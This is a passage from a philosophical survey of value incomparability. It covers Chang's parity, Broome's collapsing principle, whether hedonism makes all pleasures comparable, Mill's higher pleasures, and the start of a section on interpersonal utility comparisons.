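Anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. If the two careers were equally good, an extra ten dollars would therefore make the clarinet career better. Since it does not, the careers are not equally good, and neither is better than the other.

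No assignment of single numbers can measure these three careers. By the first premise, neither original career is better, so neither can have a higher score, and their scores must be equal. The improved clarinet career must score higher than the original one, and therefore higher than the law career. That would make it better than the law career, which contradicts the third premise. The careers have the same structure as the flats, with z as the clarinet career, x as the improved one and y as the law career. One-way scores are easy to assign to them, but the law career's position relative to the other two will have no basis.

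Replacing numbers with intervals helps only a little. Fishburn discusses orderings in which each item gets an interval, and one item is better than another when its whole interval lies above the other's. The three careers fit this if the clarinet career gets 2 to 3, the improved clarinet career 4 to 5, and the law career 2.5 to 4.5. But the intervals fail if we also add ten dollars to the law career and this does not make it better than the clarinet career. Each improved career's interval must lie wholly above the original's. The improved version of whichever original has the higher top therefore lies wholly above the other original too, so the intervals rank two careers that should not be ranked. Chang, in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, also argues, with a proof, that intervals of value cannot model the cases Chang has in mind.

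The premises seem plausible in many other cases. Carlson (2003), in *John Broomes argument mot ojämförbara värden*, asks whether Cantor's diagonal proof is more or less impressive than St Peter's Basilica. A slightly finer dome would hardly settle the question. Some examples are not about value. In 1975 the philosopher Hans Kamp imagined that Smith is less quick-witted than Jones but much better at solving mathematical problems. Both abilities count towards cleverness, and the meaning of "clever" doesn't determine how to weigh them.

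People can reject the argument by doubting the first or third premise, or accept it and deny that its conclusion amounts to incomparability. Raz, however, thinks the argument shows that the careers are incomparable.

### Parity and imprecise equality

Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they are not equal, but thinks they may still be comparable. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang imagines a community that believes one thing can only be better or worse than another. Its members would call two equally good fish incomparable, and a neighbour would tell them they had overlooked equality. Chang thinks people who recognise only three relations may be making the same kind of mistake, since the ordinary idea of comparability does not determine how many there are.

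Chang's second argument for a fourth relation, in *The possibility of parity* (2002), is the chaining argument. It concerns the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, who seem to pass the small improvement test. The argument starts with an imaginary sculptor so bad that he is clearly less creative than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. A series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last in one way, then leads from this sculptor to Michelangelo. Chang holds that a small difference of one kind cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Since neither artist is more creative and they are not equally creative, Chang concludes that they are on a par.

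A series of small steps can lead to a false conclusion when a term is vague. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the chaining argument goes wrong in the same way because "comparable with" is vague, and that Chang's attempt to defend the term as precise fails.

The flats raise a separate difficulty for the chaining principle. Flat y, at (1, 2), is better than a flat at (1, 0) because it is brighter and equally quiet. If the second flat were very slightly quieter, at (1.01, 0), the two could no longer be ranked, so a tiny difference in quietness alone would end comparability. Chang can plausibly reply that being more creative does not require superiority on every dimension. But then the chaining principle depends on what creativity is like and cannot be a general truth about comparison.

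Like equality, parity is symmetric on Chang's account, but nothing is on a par with itself, and two items that are each on a par with a third may not be on a par with each other. For example, the improved and original clarinet careers may each be on a par with the law career, though the improved one is better than the original. Chang explains this by distinguishing the size of a difference in value from its direction. When one item is better, the difference has a size and favours that item. When two items are equal, the difference is zero. When they are on a par, the difference has a size but favours neither.

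If Chang is right, two items can be comparable even if no single-number measure covers both, because such a measure requires one of them to be at least as good as the other.

Parfit's proposal starts from a similar case: two poets and a novelist compete for a literary prize. Neither the First Poet nor the Novelist is worse than the other. The Second Poet is slightly better than the First, but this need not make him better than the Novelist. Parfit concludes that the First Poet and the Novelist are only roughly, or imprecisely, equal. He holds that this imprecision does not come from vague words and would remain even if we knew all the facts.

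Chang agrees that a difference in value can have a rough size without a unit, but denies that imprecise equality is a kind of equality. Improving one of two equal things puts it ahead, whereas improving one of two imprecisely equal things need not. On Chang's view, Parfit should therefore recognise imprecise equality as a fourth relation. This objection seems right as far as the small improvement argument goes, because a relation that lets the argument's premises all be true cannot be the equality that its conclusion rules out.

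The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz offers another account of parity, which explains value in terms of the preferences that people may or must have. One item is better than another if everyone is rationally required to prefer it, and two items are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either. Each function in a multi-utility family can then naturally be read as one permissible set of preferences, and an item is better only when every function scores it higher. But the family does not show whether this reading is correct, because philosophers who believe in incomparability, or who think the whole problem is vagueness, can use the same functions.

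### Vagueness and ignorance

Some philosophers think that one of the three ordinary relations holds between the two careers, but that it is indeterminate which one, because "better" is vague, as "happy" is. On this view, the first and third premises of the small improvement argument are indeterminate rather than true, and we mistake them for truths because we cannot assert their opposites either. Each function in a multi-utility family would then be one acceptable way to make "better" precise.

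John Broome has argued that vagueness not only can explain such cases but leaves no room for incomparability. His argument depends on what he calls the collapsing principle. In its simplest form, it says that if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. We can apply it to a series of clarinet careers whose salaries rise from very low to very high, each compared with the same law career:

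1. At the bottom of the series the law career is clearly better, and at the top the clarinet career is. Suppose that there is a zone between them where neither is better and the two are not equal.
2. "Better" is vague, so the upper edge of this zone should be blurred. There should be some clarinet career near the edge for which it is false that the law career is better, and indeterminate whether the clarinet career is better.
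3. By the collapsing principle, that clarinet career is simply better. So it is not indeterminate after all, and the edge is sharp.
4. The same reasoning makes the lower edge sharp. Sharp edges are hard to believe in for a vague word like "better", so there is no such zone.

The argument does not affect a zone that contains only vagueness. In that zone, it is not false that the law career is better, and it is not false that the clarinet career is better, so the collapsing principle does not apply.

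Broome supports the principle with the image of a balance, which needs only the slightest asymmetry to tip. Chang replies that this makes sense only for things we can measure in cardinal units, and that most values can't be measured that way. Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, also finds the principle dubious and the argument therefore unconvincing.

*The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2022) gives a counterexample which suggests that the principle fails even for weight. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The statue is certainly not lighter than the original bronze, and it is not false that the statue is heavier, so by the principle it is heavier. The statue is also certainly not heavier than the original bronze and the crown together, and it is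 not false that it is lighter, so by the principle it is lighter. Together, these results imply that only some of the crown is part of the statue, which nobody believes. Weight has units and can be measured on a balance, so the problem cannot come only from applying the principle to values that lack units.

Without the collapsing principle, vagueness and incomparability can both exist. Rabinowicz's model allows both, as *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (2009) explains. But defenders of the vagueness reading argue that everybody already accepts that "better" is vague, so if vagueness accounts for the hard cases, there is no reason to add incomparability or a fourth relation. It is therefore fair to expect Chang and Raz to show that some hard cases are not just borderline ones.

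Ignorance may also explain why nobody can rank the careers. The legal philosopher Donald Regan argued in 1997, from the demands of practical reason, that any two things are comparable in G. E. Moore's sense of "good". If so, there is a right answer about the careers, and people who find none do not know enough about what the two lives would be like. This would also explain their reaction to the ten dollars. Suppose that two sealed jars contain unknown numbers of coins, and somebody adds one coin to the first. We would be no more willing than before to say that the first jar contains more, even though the numbers of coins are comparable.

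The analogy shows that being unmoved by a small improvement is weak evidence against a ranking. It helps less with people who already know both careers well. We could settle the question about the jars by counting the coins, but someone could know every fact about the careers' salaries, hours and music and still not know what else to look for. Parfit denies the ignorance view by claiming that the imprecision would remain even with full knowledge, and neither side has a test that would decide between them.

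### The argument from the meaning of "better"

Dorr and colleagues argue that incomparability is impossible for any comparative in natural language, from "healthier" to "more beautiful". They claim that if each of two things is at least as F as itself, then one of them is at least as F as the other. The "if" clause excludes noncomparable items, such as the Eiffel Tower and the square root of two with respect to height. The claim also rules out parity, since neither of two items on a par is at least as good as the other.

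Part of their evidence is how people reason. From "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's", everyone infers that Kyle's paper is better. If the papers could be incomparable, the first statement could be true and the second false, so the inference would be a mistake. An opponent might say that people who compare two papers assume the papers are comparable. But "Taylor's paper might be better than Kyle's" sounds fine even when one paper is better written and the other more accurate, and nobody would ask why the speaker assumes the papers are comparable.

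The second objection to the small improvement argument assumes Strong Monotonicity, the principle that anything good is better than anything that is not good. In a series of clarinet careers that runs from bad to good, each paying ten dollars a year more than the last, some career that is not good is followed by one that is. If the small improvement argument is right, some law career should be incomparable with both. But that law career is either good or not good. If it is good, it is better than the clarinet career that is not, and if it is not good, the good clarinet career is better than it. Either way, it is comparable with at least one of the two clarinet careers.

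Defenders of incomparability could say that no law career is incomparable with both members of that pair. This looks arbitrary, since ten dollars matters no more there than elsewhere in the series. They would also have to make the same claim for "very good", "extremely good" and every other such phrase. Their better option is to reject Strong Monotonicity. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlson 2024) responds to the arguments that depend on that principle.

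To see what rejecting it would involve, suppose that a flat is good if it scores at least 1 for both quiet and light. Then y is good and z is not, but y is not better than z, because z is quieter. This is not a contradiction, although "y is good and z isn't, but y is no better" sounds odd. Dorr and colleagues would say that it sounds odd because the relation used to compare the flats is not what "better" means. They discuss a similar case, in which Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* is more edifying than *The Lord of the Rings* but less entertaining. They accept that neither book is at least as edifying and entertaining as the other, but argue that "edifying and entertaining" makes two comparisons at once and is not a genuine comparative.

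Rast's warning about "twice as good" applies here too, since the way people talk may not reveal what value is like. But this argument for comparability is harder to dismiss, because the small improvement argument against it needs "at least as good as" to be transitive, and a large part of the case for transitivity is that denying it sounds like a contradiction. Anyone who trusts that evidence should explain why similar evidence for comparability is misleading. Dorr and colleagues explain the hard cases as borderline cases of a vague word.

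If they are right, "better" always gives a complete ordering of the things it applies to, and every countable collection of those things has at least an ordinal measure. The tenant would still not know which of her scoring rules to use. Her four rules order the flats in four different ways, so at most one could match how good the flats are overall. If "better" is vague, there may be no determinate fact about which one does.

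## Whether a single pleasure scale makes all pleasures comparable

The tenant had trouble scoring her flats because she had to weigh quiet against light. Hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only basic value, seems to remove this difficulty. If quiet and light are good only because they bring pleasure, she just has to ask which flat would bring her more of it, and it seems that question must have an answer. According to Chang, many philosophers who accept this reasoning have also thought that incomparability would defeat classical utilitarianism.

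The argument has four premises:

1. Everything good is good as an amount of pleasure.
2. Pleasure is a single quantity.
3. Any two amounts of a single quantity are comparable.
4. A larger amount of pleasure is always better than a smaller one.

Together, these premises imply that any two good things are comparable. If one contains more pleasure than the other, it is better by the fourth premise. If they contain the same amount, they are equally good because, by the first premise, nothing else could make one of them better.

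The first premise is controversial, but we can grant it here to see what follows. It also allows more variety than it seems to. Heathwood (2015), in *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, explains that a monist can accept a long list of good things, provided that the same feature makes all of them good. A hedonist can therefore list friendship, health and music if pleasure is what makes each of them good. We consider only one person's pleasures here, since comparing the pleasures of different people raises separate problems.

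### Exchanging intensity for duration

Bentham named seven things to consider when valuing a pleasure: its intensity, its duration, how certain it is, how soon it will come, how likely it is to lead to more pleasure, how unlikely it is to lead to pain, and how many people will feel it. In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, Moen (2012) points out that only intensity and duration belong to the pleasure itself. The other five concern its causes and effects, or how many people share it.

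Even two dimensions are enough to cause trouble. Suppose the woman's afternoon in the sun lasted 180 minutes at an intensity of 2, and her joy at the good news lasted 10 minutes at an intensity of 10. To say which contained more pleasure, a hedonist needs a rate of exchange between intensity and duration. Here are two candidates:

| Pleasure | Minutes | Intensity | Minutes × intensity | Minutes × intensity squared |
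|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon in the sun | 180 | 2 | 360 | 720 |
| Good news | 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The first rule ranks the afternoon well above the news, and the second ranks the news higher. Both rules get the easy cases right, ranking the more intense of two equally long pleasures higher, and the longer of two equally intense ones. So far, the two pleasures are like two of the tenant's flats, with intensity and duration in place of quiet and light.

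The first rule may seem more natural, but its results are meaningful only if intensity has a ratio scale. If the woman's intensities only rank her pleasures, their squares represent those pleasures equally well, and the table shows that squaring can reverse the result. An interval scale isn't enough either, because it would let us subtract 1.6 from both intensities, and the first rule would then give the afternoon 72 and the news 84. A hedonist can reasonably say that intensity has a real zero, where an experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, but it is harder to say what makes the news five times as intense as the afternoon.

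The hedonist could try to define such ratios by trades, so that the pleasure of the news is five times as intense as the pleasure of the sun if one minute of the news is exactly as good as five minutes in the sun. Multiplying minutes by intensity would then give the right totals by definition. But the definition works only if some number of minutes in the sun is exactly as good as a minute of the news, and someone who doubts that the two pleasures are comparable will deny this.

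Hedonism can remain a monist theory even if describing a pleasure takes two numbers, one for intensity and one for duration. Hedden and Muñoz distinguish a dimension of value, a respect in which things can be good or bad, from a mere characteristic of the thing being evaluated. In an example they take from the philosopher Larry Temkin, a slight pleasure and an intense pain both last 100 hours. That length is good in the pleasure and bad in the pain, so length itself is not a way of being good. A monist can hold that total pleasure is the only dimension of value, and that intensity and duration merely describe the pleasures that contribute to it. On this view, a short, intense pleasure can fully replace a long, dull one.

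This makes the second premise coherent, but it does not establish how much duration makes up for a given loss of intensity. "Total pleasure" refers to a single quantity only if there is a fact about that. The philosopher Franz Brentano thought claims about such trade-offs were absurd in at least some cases. Heathwood quotes his remark that a person would look foolish for saying that the pleasure of a good cigar, made 127 times more intense, would equal the pleasure of listening to a Beethoven symphony.

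Brentano's example is absurd partly because it gives a precise number, as "1.38 times as friendly" does. A hedonist could say that Beethoven gives more pleasure than a cigar without naming a ratio. The example is therefore better evidence against a precise unit of pleasure than against a ranking of pleasures. But the argument from monism requires a ranking of every pair, including the afternoon and the news, and so far it provides no way to produce one.

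### Whether pleasures have anything in common

An older objection to the second premise is that pleasures share nothing that a scale could measure. In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates says that a fool takes pleasure in foolish hopes and a wise man in his wisdom, and that only a fool would call these pleasures alike. Parfit finds no distinctive quality common to the pleasures of quenching a strong thirst, hearing music, working out a hard problem and knowing that a son or daughter is happy. If he is right, "pleasant" may work like "sharp" in Aristotle's example, which means one thing for a pen and another for a musical note.

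One reply is that pleasures are alike in how we respond to them. They are the experiences we want to have or to continue. Wants can be stronger or weaker, so the hedonist could rank pleasures by how much we want them. Moen objects that this reply gets the explanation backwards. People want pancakes because pancakes taste good. If tasting good consisted in being wanted, they would want pancakes because they wanted them. People can also enjoy a pleasant surprise before they have time to form any desire about it.

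Bentham's answer, as Moen reads him, was that pleasure is separate from the experiences it accompanies. Moen compares this to an inner meter that rises or falls whatever the source of the pleasure, as a thermometer does whether sunlight or boiling water heats it. But people who jam a finger seem to feel one thing, a pain in the finger, rather than a neutral sensation there and a separate drop in their general level of pleasure. Someone who eats chocolate while pinching a finger can also feel a mild pleasure and a mild pain at the same time, which a meter with a single reading cannot show.

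Moen himself holds that pleasantness is a dimension along which experiences vary, as loudness is a dimension along which sounds vary, a comparison that comes from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. A symphony, falling rain and a bird's song sound nothing alike, but each is loud to some degree, and we can often say which is loudest. Loudness is not an extra sound we hear in each of them. Similarly, the taste of ice cream and the feeling of being loved could differ in every other quality and still both be pleasant to some degree. According to Moen, pleasures are commensurable because a dimension, by its nature, allows for more and less.

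This is a good answer to Parfit's list. A person who looks for pleasure as a separate ingredient in each experience will not find it, but would not find loudness that way either. *Hedonic Tone and the Heterogeneity of Pleasure* (2012) also argues that neither introspection nor science gives clear evidence that pleasures lack a shared quality. Moen adds that people rank pleasures all the time. They say that bread is less pleasant to eat than cookies but more pleasant than flour, and that the first few slices are more pleasant than the seventh.

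However, the analogy with loudness does not support everything the hedonist needs. Moen calls pleasures commensurable if we can rank them on a single quantitative scale, which does not by itself require a unit. Loudness is a poor model for anyone who wants a unit, because the British Association's committee failed to agree about loudness. Even a perfect scale of pleasantness would give only the intensity of an experience at a moment, and it would remain just as uncertain how to weigh that intensity against duration.

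Moen's view also makes the total at each moment harder to find than it was with Bentham's meter, which combined everything into one reading. On Moen's view, the chocolate and the pinched finger each have their own degree of pleasantness or unpleasantness. That seems true to the experience, but we still need a rule for combining the two.

Pleasantness may also have several dimensions. A party can become more pleasant by becoming more joyful, and an evening at home by becoming more tranquil, but it isn't obvious that both improve along the same dimension. If joy and tranquillity are separate dimensions, we can rank one party above another and one evening above another without having any way to rank a party against an evening. Moen's analogy shows that a single dimension is compatible with the differences in how pleasures feel, but it doesn't rule out more than one.

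### Mill's higher pleasures

The utilitarian John Stuart Mill held that the value of a pleasure depends on its kind as well as its amount. He thought pleasures of the intellect are of a higher kind than bodily pleasures and can outweigh any amount of them. He counted one pleasure as more desirable than another if all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, regardless of any moral obligation to prefer it.

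Philosophers disagree about whether Mill's view, which ranks some pleasures as higher than others, is still monism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), the answer depends on what the experienced judges do. If they merely detect which pleasures are higher, there seem to be at least two basic goods. If their preference is what makes a pleasure more valuable, the only basic good may be being preferred by such judges.

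On either reading, people sometimes treat views like Mill's as cases where values have no common measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two versions of this idea, which the philosopher James Griffin calls trumping and discontinuity. One value trumps another if any amount of it is better than any amount of the other. If music trumped cigars, a second of Beethoven would be better than a lifetime of smoking, which is hard to believe. Discontinuity is weaker, since it requires only that enough of one value be better than any amount of the other. For example, a whole Beethoven symphony might be better than any amount of smoking, even if a second of it is not.

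Griffin counts both trumping and discontinuity as forms of incommensurability, but the pleasures can be compared in either case. If no amount of a lower pleasure outweighs a certain amount of a higher one, we know which is better in every such case. Trumping is a lexical priority, like that of liberty over wealth. If both pleasures come in continuous amounts and the lower one breaks ties, real numbers cannot represent the ordering, yet any two combinations of the pleasures are comparable.

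Discontinuity is possible even with a cardinal unit. Suppose one symphony is worth 12 units of value and n cigars are worth 10n/(n + 1) units. One cigar is worth 5 units, nine are worth 9, and ninety-nine 9.9. Each extra cigar adds value, but the total never reaches 10, so the symphony is better than any number of cigars. We can still measure the difference, which is 3 units for nine cigars and 2.1 for ninety-nine.

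Mill's view does threaten the hedonist's first or second premise. If pleasures of both kinds were amounts of one thing, and value were proportional to amount, enough cigars would eventually be worth more than the higher pleasure. In the example, however, the value of the cigars levels off as their number rises. If each cigar gives as much pleasure as the last, value is not proportional to the amount of pleasure. Mill can therefore reject the argument from monism and still accept its conclusion.

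Mill's test does not guarantee that all pleasures are comparable either. It gives a result when all or almost all judges who have experienced both pleasures decidedly prefer one. If the judges are evenly divided between the afternoon in the sun and the good news, the test does not show whether the two pleasures are equally good or incomparable. A hedonist who thinks the judges only detect a fact about value can suppose that there is an answer they have missed. If the judges' preferences instead make one pleasure more valuable, it is harder to see what the missing answer could be.

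### Differences in quality

Chang makes two objections to the inference from monism to comparability. The first is that monism "need not be this crude", because a single value can vary in quality as well as in amount, as Mill recognised. The woman's pleasure in the afternoon was luxurious and her pleasure in the news was sharp, and that difference may not reduce to a difference in amount. Such qualities could in principle make some pleasures incomparable, so a sophisticated form of utilitarianism could recognise only one basic value and still allow for incomparability.

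The words "in principle" matter because Chang is showing only that monism does not entail comparability, and for that it is enough that a value could have this structure. The example does not establish that the afternoon and the news are incomparable. Chang does not think they are, and says in the same essay, without defending the view, that no bearers of value are incomparable.

Chang also gives a reason to doubt that a difference in quality is ever enough to make two items incomparable. Some philosophers say that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable in creativity because music and visual art are such different kinds of achievement. Chang replies with the example of Talentlessi, a painter much like the bad sculptor in the chaining argument. Talentlessi has the same kinds of merit as Michelangelo but almost none of each, and Mozart is plainly more creative than he is. If the difference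 between music and visual art were enough to make artists incomparable in creativity, Mozart and Talentlessi would be incomparable too.

The same reply works for pleasures. A minute of weak sunshine through a window is a luxurious pleasure, like the woman's afternoon, and hearing that a missing child is safe is a sharp one, like her good news. Hearing that the child is safe is clearly the greater pleasure. So if the afternoon and the news are incomparable, the reason cannot simply be that one is luxurious and the other sharp.

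The monist can also question whether a value with several qualities is really one value. Hedden and Muñoz define a dimension of value as a genuine and distinct respect in which things can be good or bad, and to which overall value must respond. If luxuriousness and sharpness are distinct ways for a pleasure to be good, they are two dimensions of value, and Chang's example looks like a case of pluralism. Otherwise, they are characteristics like duration, and total pleasure can still be the only thing that counts. Either way, the objection would not apply to monism proper.

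Heathwood describes a hedonist position that might escape this dilemma. It holds that being pleasant is the only feature that makes anything good for us, but that different pleasures make our lives better in different ways. Smoking a cigar would have one kind of value for us, and listening to a symphony would have another.

Heathwood also raises the doubt that if all these pleasures make our lives better, they seem to share a common measure after all, which would leave no room for incomparability. But "making life better" only names a respect in which to compare pleasures. As with Reiff's reference values, that does not give us a unit or even a ranking. The position seems coherent, although a hedonist who adopts it gives up most of the simplicity that made monism attractive.

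### Too much of a good thing

Chang's second objection concerns two meanings of "more valuable". The phrase can mean having a greater quantity of a value, in the way that one stick is longer than another, or being better with respect to that value. Often, having more of a value doesn't make something better with respect to it. Somebody can be too friendly, for example, so more friendliness can be worse with respect to friendship. For some values, a greater quantity is always better. If what matters is the number of lives saved, saving four is better than saving two.

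The third premise is true if it is about quantities, because given any two amounts of one quantity, either one is larger or they are equal. Chang argues that this compares only quantities. To conclude which thing is better, we also need the fourth premise, that more is always better, which is false for many values. Two quantities of a single value can therefore be incomparable in how good they are.

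Chang gives no example of this last possibility, but we can construct one. Suppose one receptionist is too cold and another too gushing. The second is certainly friendlier, but it is much less clear whose degree of friendliness suits the job better, or whether the two are equally far from the ideal. A scale of friendliness would correctly score the second higher, but the employer could not use those scores to decide whom to hire.

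Hedden and Muñoz deny that cases like this show more of a real good to be worse. Such cases seem to threaten Strong Pareto, the principle behind the ranking of the tenant's flats. Hedden and Muñoz defend the principle by arguing that when there is an ideal amount of something, the dimension of value is closeness to that ideal, not the amount itself. A good latte, for example, needs a certain ratio of milk to coffee. Adding milk beyond that point takes the latte further from the right ratio and doesn't make it better in any way.

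On this account, the friendlier receptionist is not better in any respect merely because she is friendlier. This protects the principle but leaves open how the two receptionists compare. We could rank them by closeness to the ideal only if we could measure excessive coldness and excessive warmth on one scale of distance from it.

Two of Chang's other examples are about pleasure. In one, extra pleasure makes a life worse by making it unbalanced. Hedden and Muñoz give the original life 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning, and the second life 100 for pleasure and 50 for meaning. They suggest adding balance as a third dimension, perhaps scored at minus twice the gap between the other two. The first life then gets 0 for balance and the second gets −100, so the second is no longer at least as good on every dimension. If balance is not a dimension of value, they see no reason to think the second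 life is worse. In any case, the example is not an objection for someone who accepts the first premise, since a hedonist values meaning only for the pleasure it brings.

The other example, a 90-second roller coaster ride, is harder for the hedonist. Chang suggests that doubling its four most pleasant seconds might make the ride less pleasurable overall, because those seconds are so intense. If the change spoils the rest of the ride, the hedonist can say that the rest contains less pleasure than before. But if the remaining seconds are exactly as pleasant as they were and the ride as a whole is still less pleasurable, then the pleasure of the whole is not the sum of the pleasures of its parts. This would not refute the fourth premise.

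The opposite worry is that some improvements are too slight to count. The philosopher Cristian Constantinescu suggests that adding two mildly insightful lines to a novel may not make it a better novel. Hedden and Muñoz answer that if the lines make the novel more insightful and leave everything else as good as before, they make it slightly better. Likewise, one more second of pleasure seems to be an improvement, even if it is too small to notice.

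Their defence makes the fourth premise reasonable. If pleasure is the only dimension of value and its amount is what counts, more pleasure is better. But Strong Pareto applies only when the other dimensions are at least as good. It implies that a longer afternoon in the sun would be better than a shorter, equally pleasant one. It does not rank the afternoon against the news if intensity and duration, or luxuriousness and sharpness, are separate dimensions.

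Chang's two objections also explain the earlier puzzle of how a shared unit could guarantee comparability when a shared value does not. Anyone who accepts both claims must deny that pleasure comes in units that measure how good pleasures are. The first objection lets them deny that there are such units, because pleasures may differ in quality. The second lets them accept units of pleasure but deny that these are units of goodness.

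### A metric of merited desire

The philosopher Chris Kelly has proposed a metric that would meet both objections. His argument starts from the idea that value is connected to desire by its very concept:

1. A thing is valuable to the extent that it merits desire.
2. How valuable it is is proportional to how strong a desire it merits.
3. Any two strengths of desire are comparable.
4. So any two states of affairs are comparable in value.

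This is the strongest case for inferring comparability from a common metric, because the metric measures goodness directly. On Kelly's view, the stronger the desire something merits, the better it is, whereas a person can be too friendly. Pleasures that differ in quality can still be compared, because the luxuriousness of the afternoon and the sharpness of the news each affect how strongly we should want the pleasure, which puts both pleasures on the same scale. The argument does not depend on hedonism. If knowledge and friendship are good in their own right, each merits a desire of some strength, so they too are comparable.

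The argument's weak point is its second premise, which assumes that each thing merits a desire of exactly one strength. The philosopher Joshua Gert has proposed that a thing may instead permit a range of strengths. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Values Compared*, explains the proposal with two items, one that we may want with any strength from 2 to 4 and another with any strength from 1 to 3. We could then reasonably prefer the first, by wanting it with strength 4 and the second with strength 1, or prefer the second, by wanting it with strength 3 and the first with strength 2. Neither item is better, because nobody has to prefer either.

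Gert's version has a serious flaw. As with Fishburn's intervals, one item is better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's. Rabinowicz imagines a Mozart who lived a little longer and wrote another Requiem. If we may value the real Mozart's work at anything from 10 to 30, the range for the improved Mozart should be only slightly higher, say 11 to 31. The ranges overlap, so Gert's rule implies that the improved Mozart is not better, although he plainly is.

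Rabinowicz's remedy is to ask which whole sets of preferences are permissible, instead of setting limits for each item separately. Every permissible set ranks the improved Mozart above the real one, wherever it places them. The preferences need not have numerical strengths, and a permissible set can contain gaps, where a person neither prefers one of two items nor is indifferent between them. This keeps the connection between value and desire without needing a metric. If some reasonable people may prefer the afternoon in the sun and others the good news, neither pleasure is better, and examining more carefully what each merits would not change that.

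Kelly could reply that meriting a desire is more than permitting it, and that each thing merits one exact strength of desire even if we tolerate others. This claim is demanding, because it implies that anyone who wants an afternoon in the sun very slightly more than it merits has made a mistake. He could more plausibly say that the exact strength is vague. The argument for complete comparability would then depend on whether vagueness can explain all the hard cases, as Dorr and colleagues believe, and the metric would add little to the argument.

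Even the third premise is open to doubt, because a desire may not have a single strength. A runner's wish to finish a marathon may carry her through hours of pain, yet she might have skipped the race for a friend's birthday lunch. The wish is strong when measured against the pain but weak when measured against the lunch, so one number may not be enough to describe its strength. If the desires we should have are like this one, their merited strengths may not form a complete ordering.

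Merited desire, like any other measure, works only if the things it measures are already comparable. Anyone who doubts that the afternoon and the news are comparable has the same reason to doubt that each merits one definite strength of desire.

### Regret for the lesser pleasure

Some philosophers think people's regrets show that pleasure cannot be a single quantity. Suppose the woman has one free day and can spend it at the beach or dancing at a friend's wedding. She chooses the wedding, correctly judging that it will give her more pleasure, but she may still regret missing the beach. Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams have argued that such regret can be rational even when the choice was correct. This would be strange if she had merely chosen more of the same thing instead of less, since somebody who takes ten coins instead of eight has no reason to miss the eight. The regret makes sense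 if the beach offered something good that the wedding lacked.

Stocker takes regret as evidence for pluralism. Hedden and Muñoz also treat it as a "telltale sign" of two dimensions of value. If a person has something to regret about choosing an option that was not worse overall, the alternative was probably better in some respect.

Thomas Hurka has replied on behalf of monism that pleasures can differ in quality while sharing a single value, so the woman can regret missing the particular pleasure of the beach without believing in a second basic value. Justin Klocksiem defends a related view, that there is only one kind of value but several distinct properties have it. Even if the wedding has more of that value, the beach has a valuable property that the wedding lacks, so on his view regret is rational and all values are still commensurable.

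These replies answer the charge that monists cannot explain regret, but they weaken the argument from monism. Hurka's reply depends on qualitative differences between pleasures, and Chang used such differences to show that a single value may allow incomparability. A hedonist who holds that the beach and the wedding differ only in amount of pleasure cannot use Hurka's explanation, and one who accepts it must show separately that the two qualities never prevent a comparison.

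Heathwood separates incomparability from uncompensability, where gaining one good does not fully make up for losing another. The woman's regret is at most a case of uncompensability. The wedding was better, so the two days were comparable and she could choose correctly. Her regret is also compatible with a common unit, since the wedding could be better by a definite amount and still lack what she would have enjoyed at the beach. People can feel the same regret after choosing between a legal career and one as a clarinetist, when neither seems better, so regret alone does not show whether the options were comparable.

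## Whether utility numbers compare one person with another

Many decisions help some people and harm others. Economists often describe how an outcome affects each person by assigning it a utility, a number that is higher when the outcome is better for that person or when the person prefers it. Suppose an outcome has a utility of 0.9 for Ann and 0.2 for Bob. Whether we can conclude that it is better for Ann than for Bob depends on where the two numbers came from.

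### Utilities from gambles

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive utilities from one person's preferences between gambles. Suppose Ann and Bob are planning a holiday together. Of all the trips on offer, Ann would most like a week in Rome and least like a week of camping. We set her utility for Rome at 1 and for camping at 0. To find her utility for another trip, X, we offer her a choice between X for certain and a gamble that gives her Rome with probability p and camping otherwise. If she is indifferent when p is 0.9, her utility for X is 0.9. The same method gives trip Y a utility of 0.4.

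The method works if Ann's preferences are complete and transitive, obey the independence axiom for mixing gambles, and meet an Archimedean condition. The Archimedean condition says that if she prefers a to b and b to c, she prefers some gamble between a and c to b, and prefers b to some other gamble between a and c. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that we can then assign utilities so that Ann always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

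We chose to give camping 0 and Rome 1. Multiplying all Ann's utilities by 20 and adding 30 gives Rome 50, camping 30 and X 48. A 90% chance of Rome and a 10% chance of camping is then worth 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 30 = 48, so the new numbers still represent her indifference between this gamble and X. Her utilities are therefore on an interval scale, and we can choose a different zero and unit for each person. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* points out that utility functions alone don't give meaning to the claim that the difference between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the difference between beer and vodka for Bob.

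Preferences between gambles may also reflect more than how good the outcomes are. Ann may insist on a 90% chance of Rome because she dislikes risk, even if X is only moderately good for her. This matters for two theorems by the economist John Harsanyi, which derive a social ranking from the sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Harsanyi thought the theorems justified utilitarianism, but the economist Amartya Sen and other critics say he never connected these utilities with well-being (Mongin and Pivato 2018). Greaves defends him in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, denying that "well-being" has a precise quantitative meaning of its own. But even if each person's utilities measure that person's well-being, we still need to know how Ann's scale relates to Bob's.

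### One choice, two scales

Bob's favourite and least favourite trips are different from Ann's, and we give them 1 and 0 on his scale. Trip X gets 0.2 and trip Y gets 0.6. The table shows what happens when Ann's numbers stay at 0.9 and 0.4 and we change Bob's.

| Bob's utilities for X and Y | Sum for X | Sum for Y | Lower utility in X | Lower utility in Y |
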